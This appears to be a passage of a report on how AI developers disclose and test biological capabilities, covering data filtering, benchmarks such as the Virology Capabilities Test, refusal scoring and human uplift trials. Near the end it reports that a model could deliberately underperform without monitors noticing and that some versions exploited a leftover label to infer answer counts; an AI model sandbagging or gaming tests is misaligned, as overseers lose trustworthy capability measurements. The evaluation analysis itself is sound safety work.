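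General models can now do work that once needed specialised models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that its general models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs attached to five targets. OpenAI calls the ability "intrinsic", but a model may have it because it reasons well or because its pretraining data were rich in protein sequences. Outsiders need a description of the data to tell which. A developer that describes biology data only for its life-science products would leave this question open for the models most people use.

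### Connecting a model to biological software

Connecting a model to other software can extend its abilities without further training. OpenAI offers a plugin that links its models to more than 50 public databases, collections of papers and biology tools. Anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's general models, although only vetted organisations can use the tuned model, GPT-Rosalind. A report that mentioned only the restriction on GPT-Rosalind would misdescribe who can use the plugin.

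Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) announced an app with over 60 ready-made skills and connections. The app can run several biological AI models, including Evo 2. At launch in June, it was open to subscribers on four paid plans, from individuals to large companies. Anthropic stresses in *Claude Science (beta)* that it is "a public beta app, not a model". It uses the same Claude models and safeguards as the subscriber's plan, and vetted research organisations can apply for broader access.

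Companies publish model reports when they release models, so if a company launches an app with dozens of scientific tools a few weeks later, the tests in the model report may not have included those tools. Scientists can also add their own software and data to Claude Science, so Anthropic could list the tools it supplies but not everything its customers connect.

A practical disclosure would give the number and main types of tools, say who can use them, and state whether the developer tested the model with them. Kolt and colleagues also include whether the model may call outside biological tools that nobody has evaluated for dangerous capabilities. Safeguards raise a similar question, because a filter designed for ordinary sentences may miss a problem in a specialised program's output.

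Tools may also reduce the effect of filtering training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use information supplied with a question, so a model that never learned a subject in training may be able to look it up with a search tool. A developer that reports excluding data should therefore say whether the released product can search the web or scientific databases.

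This does not necessarily mean the model provides uplift. The researchers point out that a person could often use the same search tool directly, in which case the model adds little to the non-AI baseline. They also say that companies that keep control of their models could benefit by leaving dual-use knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database that only trusted users can access.

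### A statement that readers can check

Suppose a developer wants its model to help with brewing but to know nothing about winemaking. It could write: "We filtered winemaking data." The sentence would be true if the company had deleted one page. A more useful version would be only a paragraph long:

> We removed documents mainly about winemaking from our pretraining data. A word list flagged 12 million of our 200 million documents, and a classifier removed 6 million of those. Two wine specialists wrote the filtering rule, and our head of safety approved it. The specialists read 1,000 randomly chosen removed documents and found 80 that were not about winemaking. They also read 1,000 flagged documents that we had kept and found 30 that were. We trained two small models that differed only in the filter. On a public winemaking test with four options per question, the filter lowered accuracy from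 61% to 29%. Accuracy fell from 75% to 74% on brewing and from 70% to 66% on the chemistry of fermentation. The models had no web search, and we did not retest them after further training.

A reader can calculate from these figures that the filter wrongly removed about 480,000 documents (8% of 6 million) and missed about 180,000 of those the word list had flagged (3% of 6 million). After allowing for guessing, the filtered model kept about 11% of its knowledge of winemaking (4 of the original 36 points). The side effects were mainly on its knowledge of fermentation chemistry, which might well matter to a brewer.

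The paragraph also shows that nobody checked the 188 million documents that contained no flagged words. If one in a thousand of them was about winemaking, another 188,000 would have gone undetected, which is more than the classifier appears to have missed, based on the specialists' figures.

To check the claims, anyone with access to the two small models could repeat the public test, and an auditor with access to the data could draw a fresh sample of 1,000 documents. For a dangerous subject, the developer would leave the word list and the sample documents out of the public version, but could still publish the counts, the error rates and the roles of the people involved.

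The same approach works for tuning. "Optimised for brewing" gives a reader almost no information. The developer could instead write that it trained the model further on 40,000 licensed brewery records, and that the model's score for diagnosing stalled fermentations rose from 52% to 64%. It could add that only registered breweries can use the model, and that the model connects to eight databases, two of which the developer has not tested for safety.

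## Reporting written and simulated tests of biological skill

A description of a model's training data suggests what it may have learned, but developers have to test the model to see what it does with that knowledge. Most of the biological results in model reports come from four kinds of benchmark. Knowledge tests are questions with set answers. In planning tests, the model designs an experiment or puts the steps of a project in order. In troubleshooting tests, it reads about a failed experiment and looks for the cause. In computer-based tasks, which developers call "agentic", it is given software and a goal, such as predicting how a protein will behave, and has to work out the steps itself.

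The model works alone in all of these tests, so the scores are only indirect evidence of uplift. Readers need a lot of detail to judge how strong that evidence is.

### The six parts of STREAM

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting these tests, grouped into six parts. A report earns a point, half a point or nothing for each one. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a weak test can score well if it describes the test fully. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer that relies on expert scores from someone else's paper has to repeat them there.

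The developer first names the kind of attacker it has in mind and the ability that would help them, and explains why the test measures that ability. Otherwise a reader may take a high score on any biology test as a sign of danger. The developer also has to state what a score would prove, because a test can give strong evidence that a model lacks an ability but only weak evidence that it has one. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues set the line at 60%, the average for science undergraduates. A model that scores below that line almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skill, because the questions are easier than helping in a real laboratory. A model that scores above it might have the skill, and needs further testing.

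The criteria on test construction and scoring keep readers from comparing numbers that only look comparable. OpenAI, for instance, took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a public benchmark on laboratory protocols, and removed the options to make them harder, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores on the original. Scores also depend on which items are included. In ReproBAIT, a test by SecureBio, an agent has to rebuild published biological AI models from the scientific papers about them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that model reached an average of 82% of the original tools' performance. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports 83% for Astra and 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol "across the same six tasks". Comparing Astra's 83% with the earlier 82% would suggest that the two models perform about equally, although they differ by 14 points on the same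 tasks.

Many developers use an AI model to grade written answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that such graders favour models from their own family, and they want developers to name the grader, describe its instructions and report how often its grades matched those of human experts.

Elicitation, the third part, guards against mistaking a half-hearted test for an incapable model. It raises enough problems to need its own discussion below.

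For model performance, the developer reports an average, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, so that nobody takes one lucky run for the model's usual standard. The kind of uncertainty matters too. SecureBio reported a virology score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for GPT-5.5, based on at least ten runs. A margin that narrow can only describe how much the score changes when the model repeats the same 322 questions. A different set of 322 similar questions could have moved the score by up to about 5.5 points:

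1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322) ≈ 0.055

The small margin applies to repeat runs on this particular test, and the large one applies to any claim about the model's general knowledge of virology.

Baseline performance bears most directly on what AI adds. A claim that a model is "better than experts" can mislead readers who do not know who the experts were, how hard they tried or what they could look up. One of OpenAI's baselines is a consensus score, which marks only the most common expert answer to each question. A group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's, so the resulting 80% is not what an ordinary expert would score.

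A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. For a test of DNA design, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with Ledidi, a free design program. Astra produced the better design in 11% of 550 tasks, so someone who already had Ledidi would have gained little from Astra on that test. This comparison comes closer to measuring added capability than most comparisons with experts do.

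In the last part, interpretation, developers have to explain how they got from the scores to a risk level, since one does not follow automatically from the other. They also have to state what evidence would change their minds and disclose notable disagreements. They also predict how near-future models will perform and report how long their staff had to consider the results before release. OpenAI partly does this for GPT-6 Astra, calling the model's High rating precautionary and saying that laboratory studies with people may change it.

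### Version, effort, tools and safeguards

A model's name alone does not identify the version or settings tested. In April 2026, SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World Class Bio, a test of very rare specialist knowledge. That summer it scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. The versions or settings probably differed, but a reader who knows only the name "GPT-5.5" cannot tell which score to use.

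Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model spends thinking before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* explains that the company runs its safety tests at the lowest setting, which most people use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice is reasonable, but the results describe two different configurations, so together they don't show that a model with the measured skill refuses the measured share of bad requests.

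Tools can raise a model's score or make no difference. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, OpenAI's software for agentic work, and reported the scores without Codex in a footnote. The model scored about 68% on World Class Bio both with and without Codex.

Safeguards cause the most confusion. A developer can test a model with everything switched on, or with the separate filters off but the model's own trained refusals intact. It can also use a "railfree" or "helpful-only" version, which has neither. If the model still refuses questions, somebody has to decide how to score the refusals. OpenAI publishes two scores for each of the four tests it uses to judge whether a model could help novices. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

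| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the third test, the raw score corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, and the adjusted score to 54. The difference is 16 refusals. SecureBio handles refusals in another way, by leaving them out of the calculation:

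38 ÷ (60 − 16) ≈ 86%

The same answers can therefore score 63%, 86% or 90%, and only the first is below the expert threshold. OpenAI's adjustment is the most cautious because it assumes the model would have answered every refused question correctly, while SecureBio's assumes the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others.

That assumption is less reliable when a model refuses many questions. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a test about human pathogens, but SecureBio notes that Claude had refused over 90% of the questions. The few it answered may have been the easy ones.

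Testing a version of the model without refusals avoids the guesswork, but removing refusals can also damage the model's abilities. On a protein-prediction test, OpenAI recorded 0.40 for the ordinary Astra and 0.35 for a helpful-only version. McCaslin and colleagues had noticed the same effect in earlier reports and recommend testing with and without safeguards.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

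The first test in the table is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the most prominent attempt at a written test of tacit knowledge. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote its 322 questions and reviewed one another's. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio chose practical methods with dual-use potential and left out overtly hazardous material.

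The marking makes guessing almost useless. A question with four statements has 15 possible answers, if at least one statement is true, and a question with ten has 1,023. The marking also gives low scores to people who know much of the material. According to OpenAI, the 36 experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. Suppose an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and a question has six statements. The chance of getting the whole question right is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who was right 92% of the time would score about 61%, so a moderate difference in knowledge becomes a very large difference in score.

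OpenAI's 31% threshold is its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score. The card does not mention whether the experts could search the internet, so a reader cannot use their scores as a non-AI baseline.

Scores have kept rising. GPT-5.5 reached 52% in April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol about 54% a few months later, and GPT-6 Astra 57.8% in September. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about 61%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was next to it at the top of SecureBio's chart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert and GPT-5.5 the second, although most experts answered only some of the questions. These comparisons are still more reliable than comparisons between the companies' own reports, because one organisation ran all the tests.

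SecureBio has also written a second edition that is harder to pass by exploiting clues in the wording. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each scored about the same on it as on the original, which is fairly good evidence that their high scores do not depend on those clues.

### Can a written test capture tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is seldom written down, so the designers of written tests get it from people who have it. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write out protocols they had used themselves, and to change several steps of any they had adapted from a publication. The scientists then invented realistic mistakes and described the failures that would follow. The answers were not on any website. A model that finds the mistakes has presumably acquired some of what people learn by working in a lab, and can explain it to a beginner.

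Critics can reply that whoever writes the question has already done much of the work by describing the failure clearly and including the details that matter. A beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may report the colour of a liquid when the clue was its smell. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) makes the related point that real laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from images in scientific papers may miss. The company therefore created BioBasicsBench, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data.

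Peppin and colleagues object that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and better data would not answer this objection. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts biology with hacking, where a model can find and exploit a weakness entirely on a computer.

The critics are right that a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test does not show that a model can help a beginner, because a model can know why an experiment failed and still be unable to help someone who cannot carry out the repair. A low score would be good evidence that a model is not yet a useful troubleshooter, since a model that could not diagnose a fault from an expert's clear description would hardly do better with a beginner's muddled one. But since at least early 2026, leading models have been too capable for the test to be useful in this way.

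### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio's April assessment shows that a careful tester can learn a lot in a week, though much remains uncertain. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's separate biological filters off. It gave the newer version four written tests at a very high reasoning setting.

| Test | Subject | Score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
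| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | 0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | 0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on selected pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Rare specialist knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The model outscored all the human experts on each test, except for one person who had answered just two World Class Bio questions.

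The agentic results were less clear. On three tasks that involved designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot, GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert but set no records. SecureBio found that the model's biological reasoning was strong but that it sometimes failed because of trivial errors, such as bad indentation in a program. On nine protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that its remaining answers supported few conclusions.

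Even refusals were hard to count, because the model sometimes said it could not help, proposed a safer alternative, and then gave information that met part of the original request. A report that counts such statements as refusals will overstate how much help the model withheld.

Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. They found that the models tended to discuss concepts but withhold practical detail. SecureBio judged that this probably limits uplift for novices, but that the models could still help experienced people plan. It reported that it had not systematically tested whether users could bypass the refusals.

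### The tests in the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 rates the model High in biology, the same level as its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads the results as slightly lower on the tests for the High level and slightly higher on those for the Critical level. The card lists both groups of tests separately from "additional informational assessments". STREAM calls for that kind of distinction because readers otherwise tend to give every test equal weight.

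Turner picks out three new tests. OpenAI describes all of them as exploratory.

Bio-Probe measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public, so the model could not have read them. However, 21 results are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model favored the correct outcome on 14 of them, its accuracy would be 67%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 87%, so the model might be no better than chance.

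In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy against results the model has not seen. It grades novelty separately, and this grade is less objective because it depends on what the grader already knows. OpenAI reasons that open-ended creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for.

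The third test, by Sequitur Research, simulates a laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results, a job that would take weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiment, operated simulated instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no guidance after the start. This is closer to real work than any questionnaire. But a simulation can include only the accidents its builders thought of, and this one assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do in a garage. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

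The card also describes an unscored exercise. Two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without guardrails to look for dangerous ideas, with short, open-ended prompts like those of someone without specialist knowledge. OpenAI withheld the details but published its conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is useful evidence about simple prompts, but it does not show what a specialist could get from the model with more persistent prompting.

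### When a test stops being informative

A benchmark is saturated when better models no longer get clearly better scores. This can happen well below 100%, because some questions have wrong or disputed answers. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests in the table above for this reason, although Astra's raw scores on them were only 63% and 48%.

A test can also stop being useful for safety decisions while it still separates models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, but both score far above the experts, as did the models before them. A new flagship model is now unlikely to score low enough to rule out the ability being tested, so reporting that it "again exceeded the expert baseline" gives regular readers of these reports no new information.

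Developers have responded with harder tests. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests that compare predictions with laboratory measurements, and the model fell short of the threshold on all of them. In one, it studied 5,000 examples of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, then predicted how well 1,100 others would assemble. It scored 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scored much lower, at 0.288. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary, and it based those for the three newest tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

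Conclusions from a hard test depend more on low scores, which have their own weaknesses. OpenAI retired one protein test after records of the model's work showed that some versions had used a label the testers left in the software to work out how many correct answers to expect. The DNA-design test used another AI model's predictions as its answer key, so a model could have improved its score by learning the other model's mistakes.

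A capable model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. The biology results don't show that it did this unprompted. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that sandbagging explains GPT-6.2's slightly lower scores, but admits that the worry comes more from the general problem than from the scores themselves. A developer that uses a low score to rule out a dangerous ability should explain why it believes the model was trying.

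### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a company publishes this claim about an invented benchmark: "Our model outperforms experts on CheeseFix, a rigorous test of cheese-making skill." A version that followed STREAM might read:

> We want to know whether the model could give a beginner the help that an experienced cheesemaker would. CheeseFix tests one part of this, finding the fault in a failed batch from a written description. We used all 120 of its short-answer questions. A typical one asks why a hard cheese turned out sour and crumbly (it became too acidic before salting). Two cheesemakers wrote the questions and answers, and two others checked them. GraderBot 2, an unmodified AI model, compared each response with the written answer. Experts re-marked 200 responses and agreed with it on 186. We tested the release version and a version trained not to refuse, both at the highest reasoning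 effort, with web search and without filters. Over ten runs, the release version averaged 58% and refused 12% of questions. The version trained not to refuse averaged 66% (range 64% to 68%), or 61% without web search. Fifteen professional cheesemakers, paid and recruited through a trade body, averaged 49% on the same questions with web search but no AI. The best scored 63%. Twenty beginners with the same tools averaged 35%. We decided before testing that only a score below 35% would rule out expert-level help, so we cannot rule it out. We would change our view if beginners with the model did no better in a dairy than beginners with a search engine. We expect our next model to exceed 75%. Three reviewers had two weeks before release to study the results. One thought the questions were too tidy to resemble real cheese-making.

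The original claim is true of the average expert. The best cheesemaker scored higher than the release version but lower than the version that never refuses. The non-refusing version also scored 31 points higher than beginners with a search engine, but that gap is not uplift, because no beginner used the model. A beginner who didn't tell the model that the cheese was sour might have gained nothing from using it.

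## Reporting trials with people at the desk and in the laboratory

To measure uplift directly, researchers give a model to some people but not to others, set both groups the same task and compare the results. Companies often call this an uplift study or uplift trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using such labels as its main term because they don't specify the study design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. A reader who finds an "uplift trial" in a model report still has to check how the researchers formed the groups and what the comparison group could use.

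### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised trial, researchers recruit one pool of people and randomly choose who gets the model. Talented and determined people then tend to spread evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. If participants could choose their own group, the AI group might attract people who are better with computers, and the researchers could mistake their skill for uplift.

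Researchers should write down the main outcome and the planned analysis before they see any results, and ideally register both publicly. This stops them from later choosing whichever outcome makes the model look safest. The people who mark the work should not know which participants had access to the model. To recruit enough people, researchers also need to calculate the trial's statistical power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size.

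Dropouts can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose 100 people try to learn to juggle, half of them with a chatbot. In the chatbot group, 20 people give up and 20 of the remaining 30 succeed. In the other group, nobody gives up and 25 of 50 succeed. The chatbot group has the higher success rate among people who stayed (67% versus 50%) but the lower rate among everyone who started (40% versus 50%). The second comparison is the safer main result, because the people who stayed may differ from those who left.

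In an appendix to the STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues give preliminary guidance on reporting uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them, though they do not score these trials under the standard. The developer should state how it defined a "novice", how it recruited participants, and what education, biology background and experience with AI they had. Some organisations use their own employees as participants, who may be more technically able than many attackers and may help each other.

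Under the guidance, a report should also describe any training participants received. Beginners often underuse a chatbot, for instance because they don't know it can examine a photograph of their experiment. A lesson in using AI reduces this problem, but if only the AI group receives it, the lesson may teach that group some biology too. Giving both groups the lesson avoids this difference. The report should also name the models, state whether their safeguards were on, and list any extra software.

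Participants don't always follow the rules. Someone in the comparison group can open a chatbot at home or pick up tips from a friend in the other group. Bonuses encourage participants to try as hard as a determined attacker might, but they also give people a reason to cheat. In a shared laboratory, one person's contaminated equipment can also ruin another's samples. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to report how they monitored participants and what notable problems they found.

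### Plans on paper

Most early trials asked participants to write a plan, which is quick and needs no laboratory. In 2024, RAND, a policy research organisation, had 15 teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Gupta and colleagues note that the viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64) and that the models dated from summer 2023. The p-value means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 64% of the time. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

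For its 2025 model reports, Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials found notable uplift, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group that small, one unusually able person can noticeably raise the average.

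Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a written virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in which the answers of people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. A plan with twice the score does not have twice the chance of working, and may have no chance if it contains one fatal error. Earlier that year, Anthropic had found that even the best plan from one of its trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

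The Amazon trial that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 used three groups. The first group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second day. The second group planned without the model and then stopped, and the third had the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The researchers could estimate how much the model helped people starting from scratch by comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two. They could estimate how much it helped people improve an existing plan by comparing the first group's plans before and after revision.

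The second estimate may exaggerate uplift. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having another day to think. This makes the lack of material uplift in biology a little more reassuring. Of the four fields in the trial, only the radiological one showed material uplift.

A company can also run a planning trial in which every participant uses an AI model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan a hypothetical laboratory project involving a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Reflection's Beam model, and others used Kimi K3, a model from another company. The researchers hid the models' names behind aliases and excluded one participant who did not finish. Reflection acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant. Even a much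 larger trial could not have shown how much more Beam helps novices than a search engine does, because every participant had a chatbot.

Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found planning tasks a "highly dubious" proxy for a real threat. Graders can judge only whether a plan looks right, because nobody carries it out.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of hands-on work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers asked novices to complete tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless stand-ins. Earlier wet-lab studies were either brief or pilots with ten people or fewer. One pilot, at Los Alamos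 National Laboratory, randomly assigned ten employees to work with or without an AI model and found no significant difference.

The paper by Hong and colleagues is a good model for reporting a trial, because it supplies nearly everything a reader needs.

| What to report | What Hong and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| Participants | 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
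| Training | Safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, for everyone, before random assignment |
| Tasks | Five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence |
| Tools in the comparison group (76 people) | The internet, with chatbots and AI-written search summaries blocked |
| Tools in the AI group (77 people) | The same internet access, plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off |
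| Time | 39 sessions of four hours, over eight weeks |
| Main outcome | Completing all three core tasks |
| Missing data | 25 people left early or missed too many sessions; the main analysis still included all 153 |
| Planned power | A 90% chance of detecting a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4% |
| Planned analysis | Trial registered before it began; detailed statistical plan registered before the researchers learned who was in which group |

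Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so the trial had much less power than planned. The researchers later calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

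The absolute difference is more informative. A standard method for small counts puts it between about −10 and +7 percentage points. Before the results were known, a panel of specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a gain of 15 points. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not raise novices' success rate on this sequence by 15 points. It is weak evidence against a gain of five points, which could still matter if many people tried.

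Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on individual tasks. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second p-value comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helped. An ordinary two-sided test would roughly double it, to about 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. The researchers also chose not to correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measured a separate skill. With a simple correction for four tasks, the result would no longer be significant.

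The paper discloses several changes of plan. The researchers replaced the main statistical test with one better suited to small counts, and after the study they lowered the success threshold for one task because the supplies they had provided made the original threshold unrealistic. The paper reports that they made both changes before they knew who had used AI, which lets readers see that they could not have picked the version that favoured one group.

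### Progress that a pass mark misses

Pass-or-fail scoring treats a person who completes nine steps out of ten the same as one who never starts. To capture the difference, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps. A statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. In the cell culture task, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

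A lead at 21 of the 22 steps is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the sixth step has passed the first five, so a few people who started well could put their group ahead at every later step. The probabilities from the statistical model are a better summary, and they suggest that a benefit is likely but do not establish it.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks to estimate the effect on a "typical" task. The estimated success rate was 1.42 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the assumptions behind the calculation are right. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so the result is more a hypothesis for the next trial to test than a finding.

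Records of what participants did and thought are useful too. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

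Results like these can change how specialists judge the danger. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once the respondents saw the results and each other's predictions. The forecasters also said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The increase in risk is smaller presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles as well.

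### Large gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, published a very different result in the same month. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several AI models, and the others could use only the internet. According to the abstract, those with AI were "4.16× more accurate".

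The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of successes to failures in the two groups. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, about three and a half times as high. That gain is large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. But "4.16 times more accurate" overstates it, so a report that gives an odds ratio should also give both success rates.

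On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while experts with internet access scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison depends partly on how long the novices spent.

The study was only partly randomised. Ten people without a science background did most of the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, but the results for those tests depend on the abilities of only ten people. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computing tasks, and the researchers assigned them at random.

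AI did not help with one of the longer tasks. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it, and they suspect that this removed much of the advantage AI would otherwise have given. A report needs to include what participants were given at the start, because it may affect how much the model helps.

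The abstract also says that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" obtaining sensitive information despite safeguards. The body of the paper describes the same figure as the share who gave no indication of difficulty. Someone who never mentioned the safeguards would fit the second description but not the first. The finding is still a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how often safeguards failed.

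### Why the two results look so different

Both studies used leading systems from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models does not explain the gap in uplift. Safeguards do not explain it either, because the laboratory trial found less uplift even with safety filters off.

The studies differed mainly in what counted as success. In the computer study, a model could supply the whole answer and the participant could copy it. On most tests, the best model alone beat the novices using AI, so some people would have done better to trust it more. In the laboratory, the participant had to turn advice into physical results. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also struggled to recognise bad answers and ask good follow-up questions.

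The ratio also depends on how well the comparison group did. On the written tests, that group got about one answer in twenty right, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the cell culture task, 55.3% of people succeeded without AI, so the ratio would have been only about 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. Comparing the ratio of 4.16 for the written tests with 1.25 for cell culture therefore exaggerates the difference between the two settings.

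The core laboratory sequence had the opposite problem. A person had to complete all three difficult tasks to pass, so AI could have helped with two of them without changing the main result.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts so far to bring empirical evidence to this debate. The two studies support the claim that mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers to hard biology questions, but nobody has shown that the same models improve novices' success across a long series of laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues caution against directly comparing estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. They want researchers to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

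### Wrong advice and missing skill

One explanation for the laboratory result was that novices lacked tacit knowledge and that no chatbot could give it to them. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) tested this explanation against the trial's records. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

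They concentrated on a task that began with choosing materials and a method. Participants could do this entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which seemed to show that hands-on work was the obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person used in their last attempt, and the numbers changed:

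| Stage | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a suitable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
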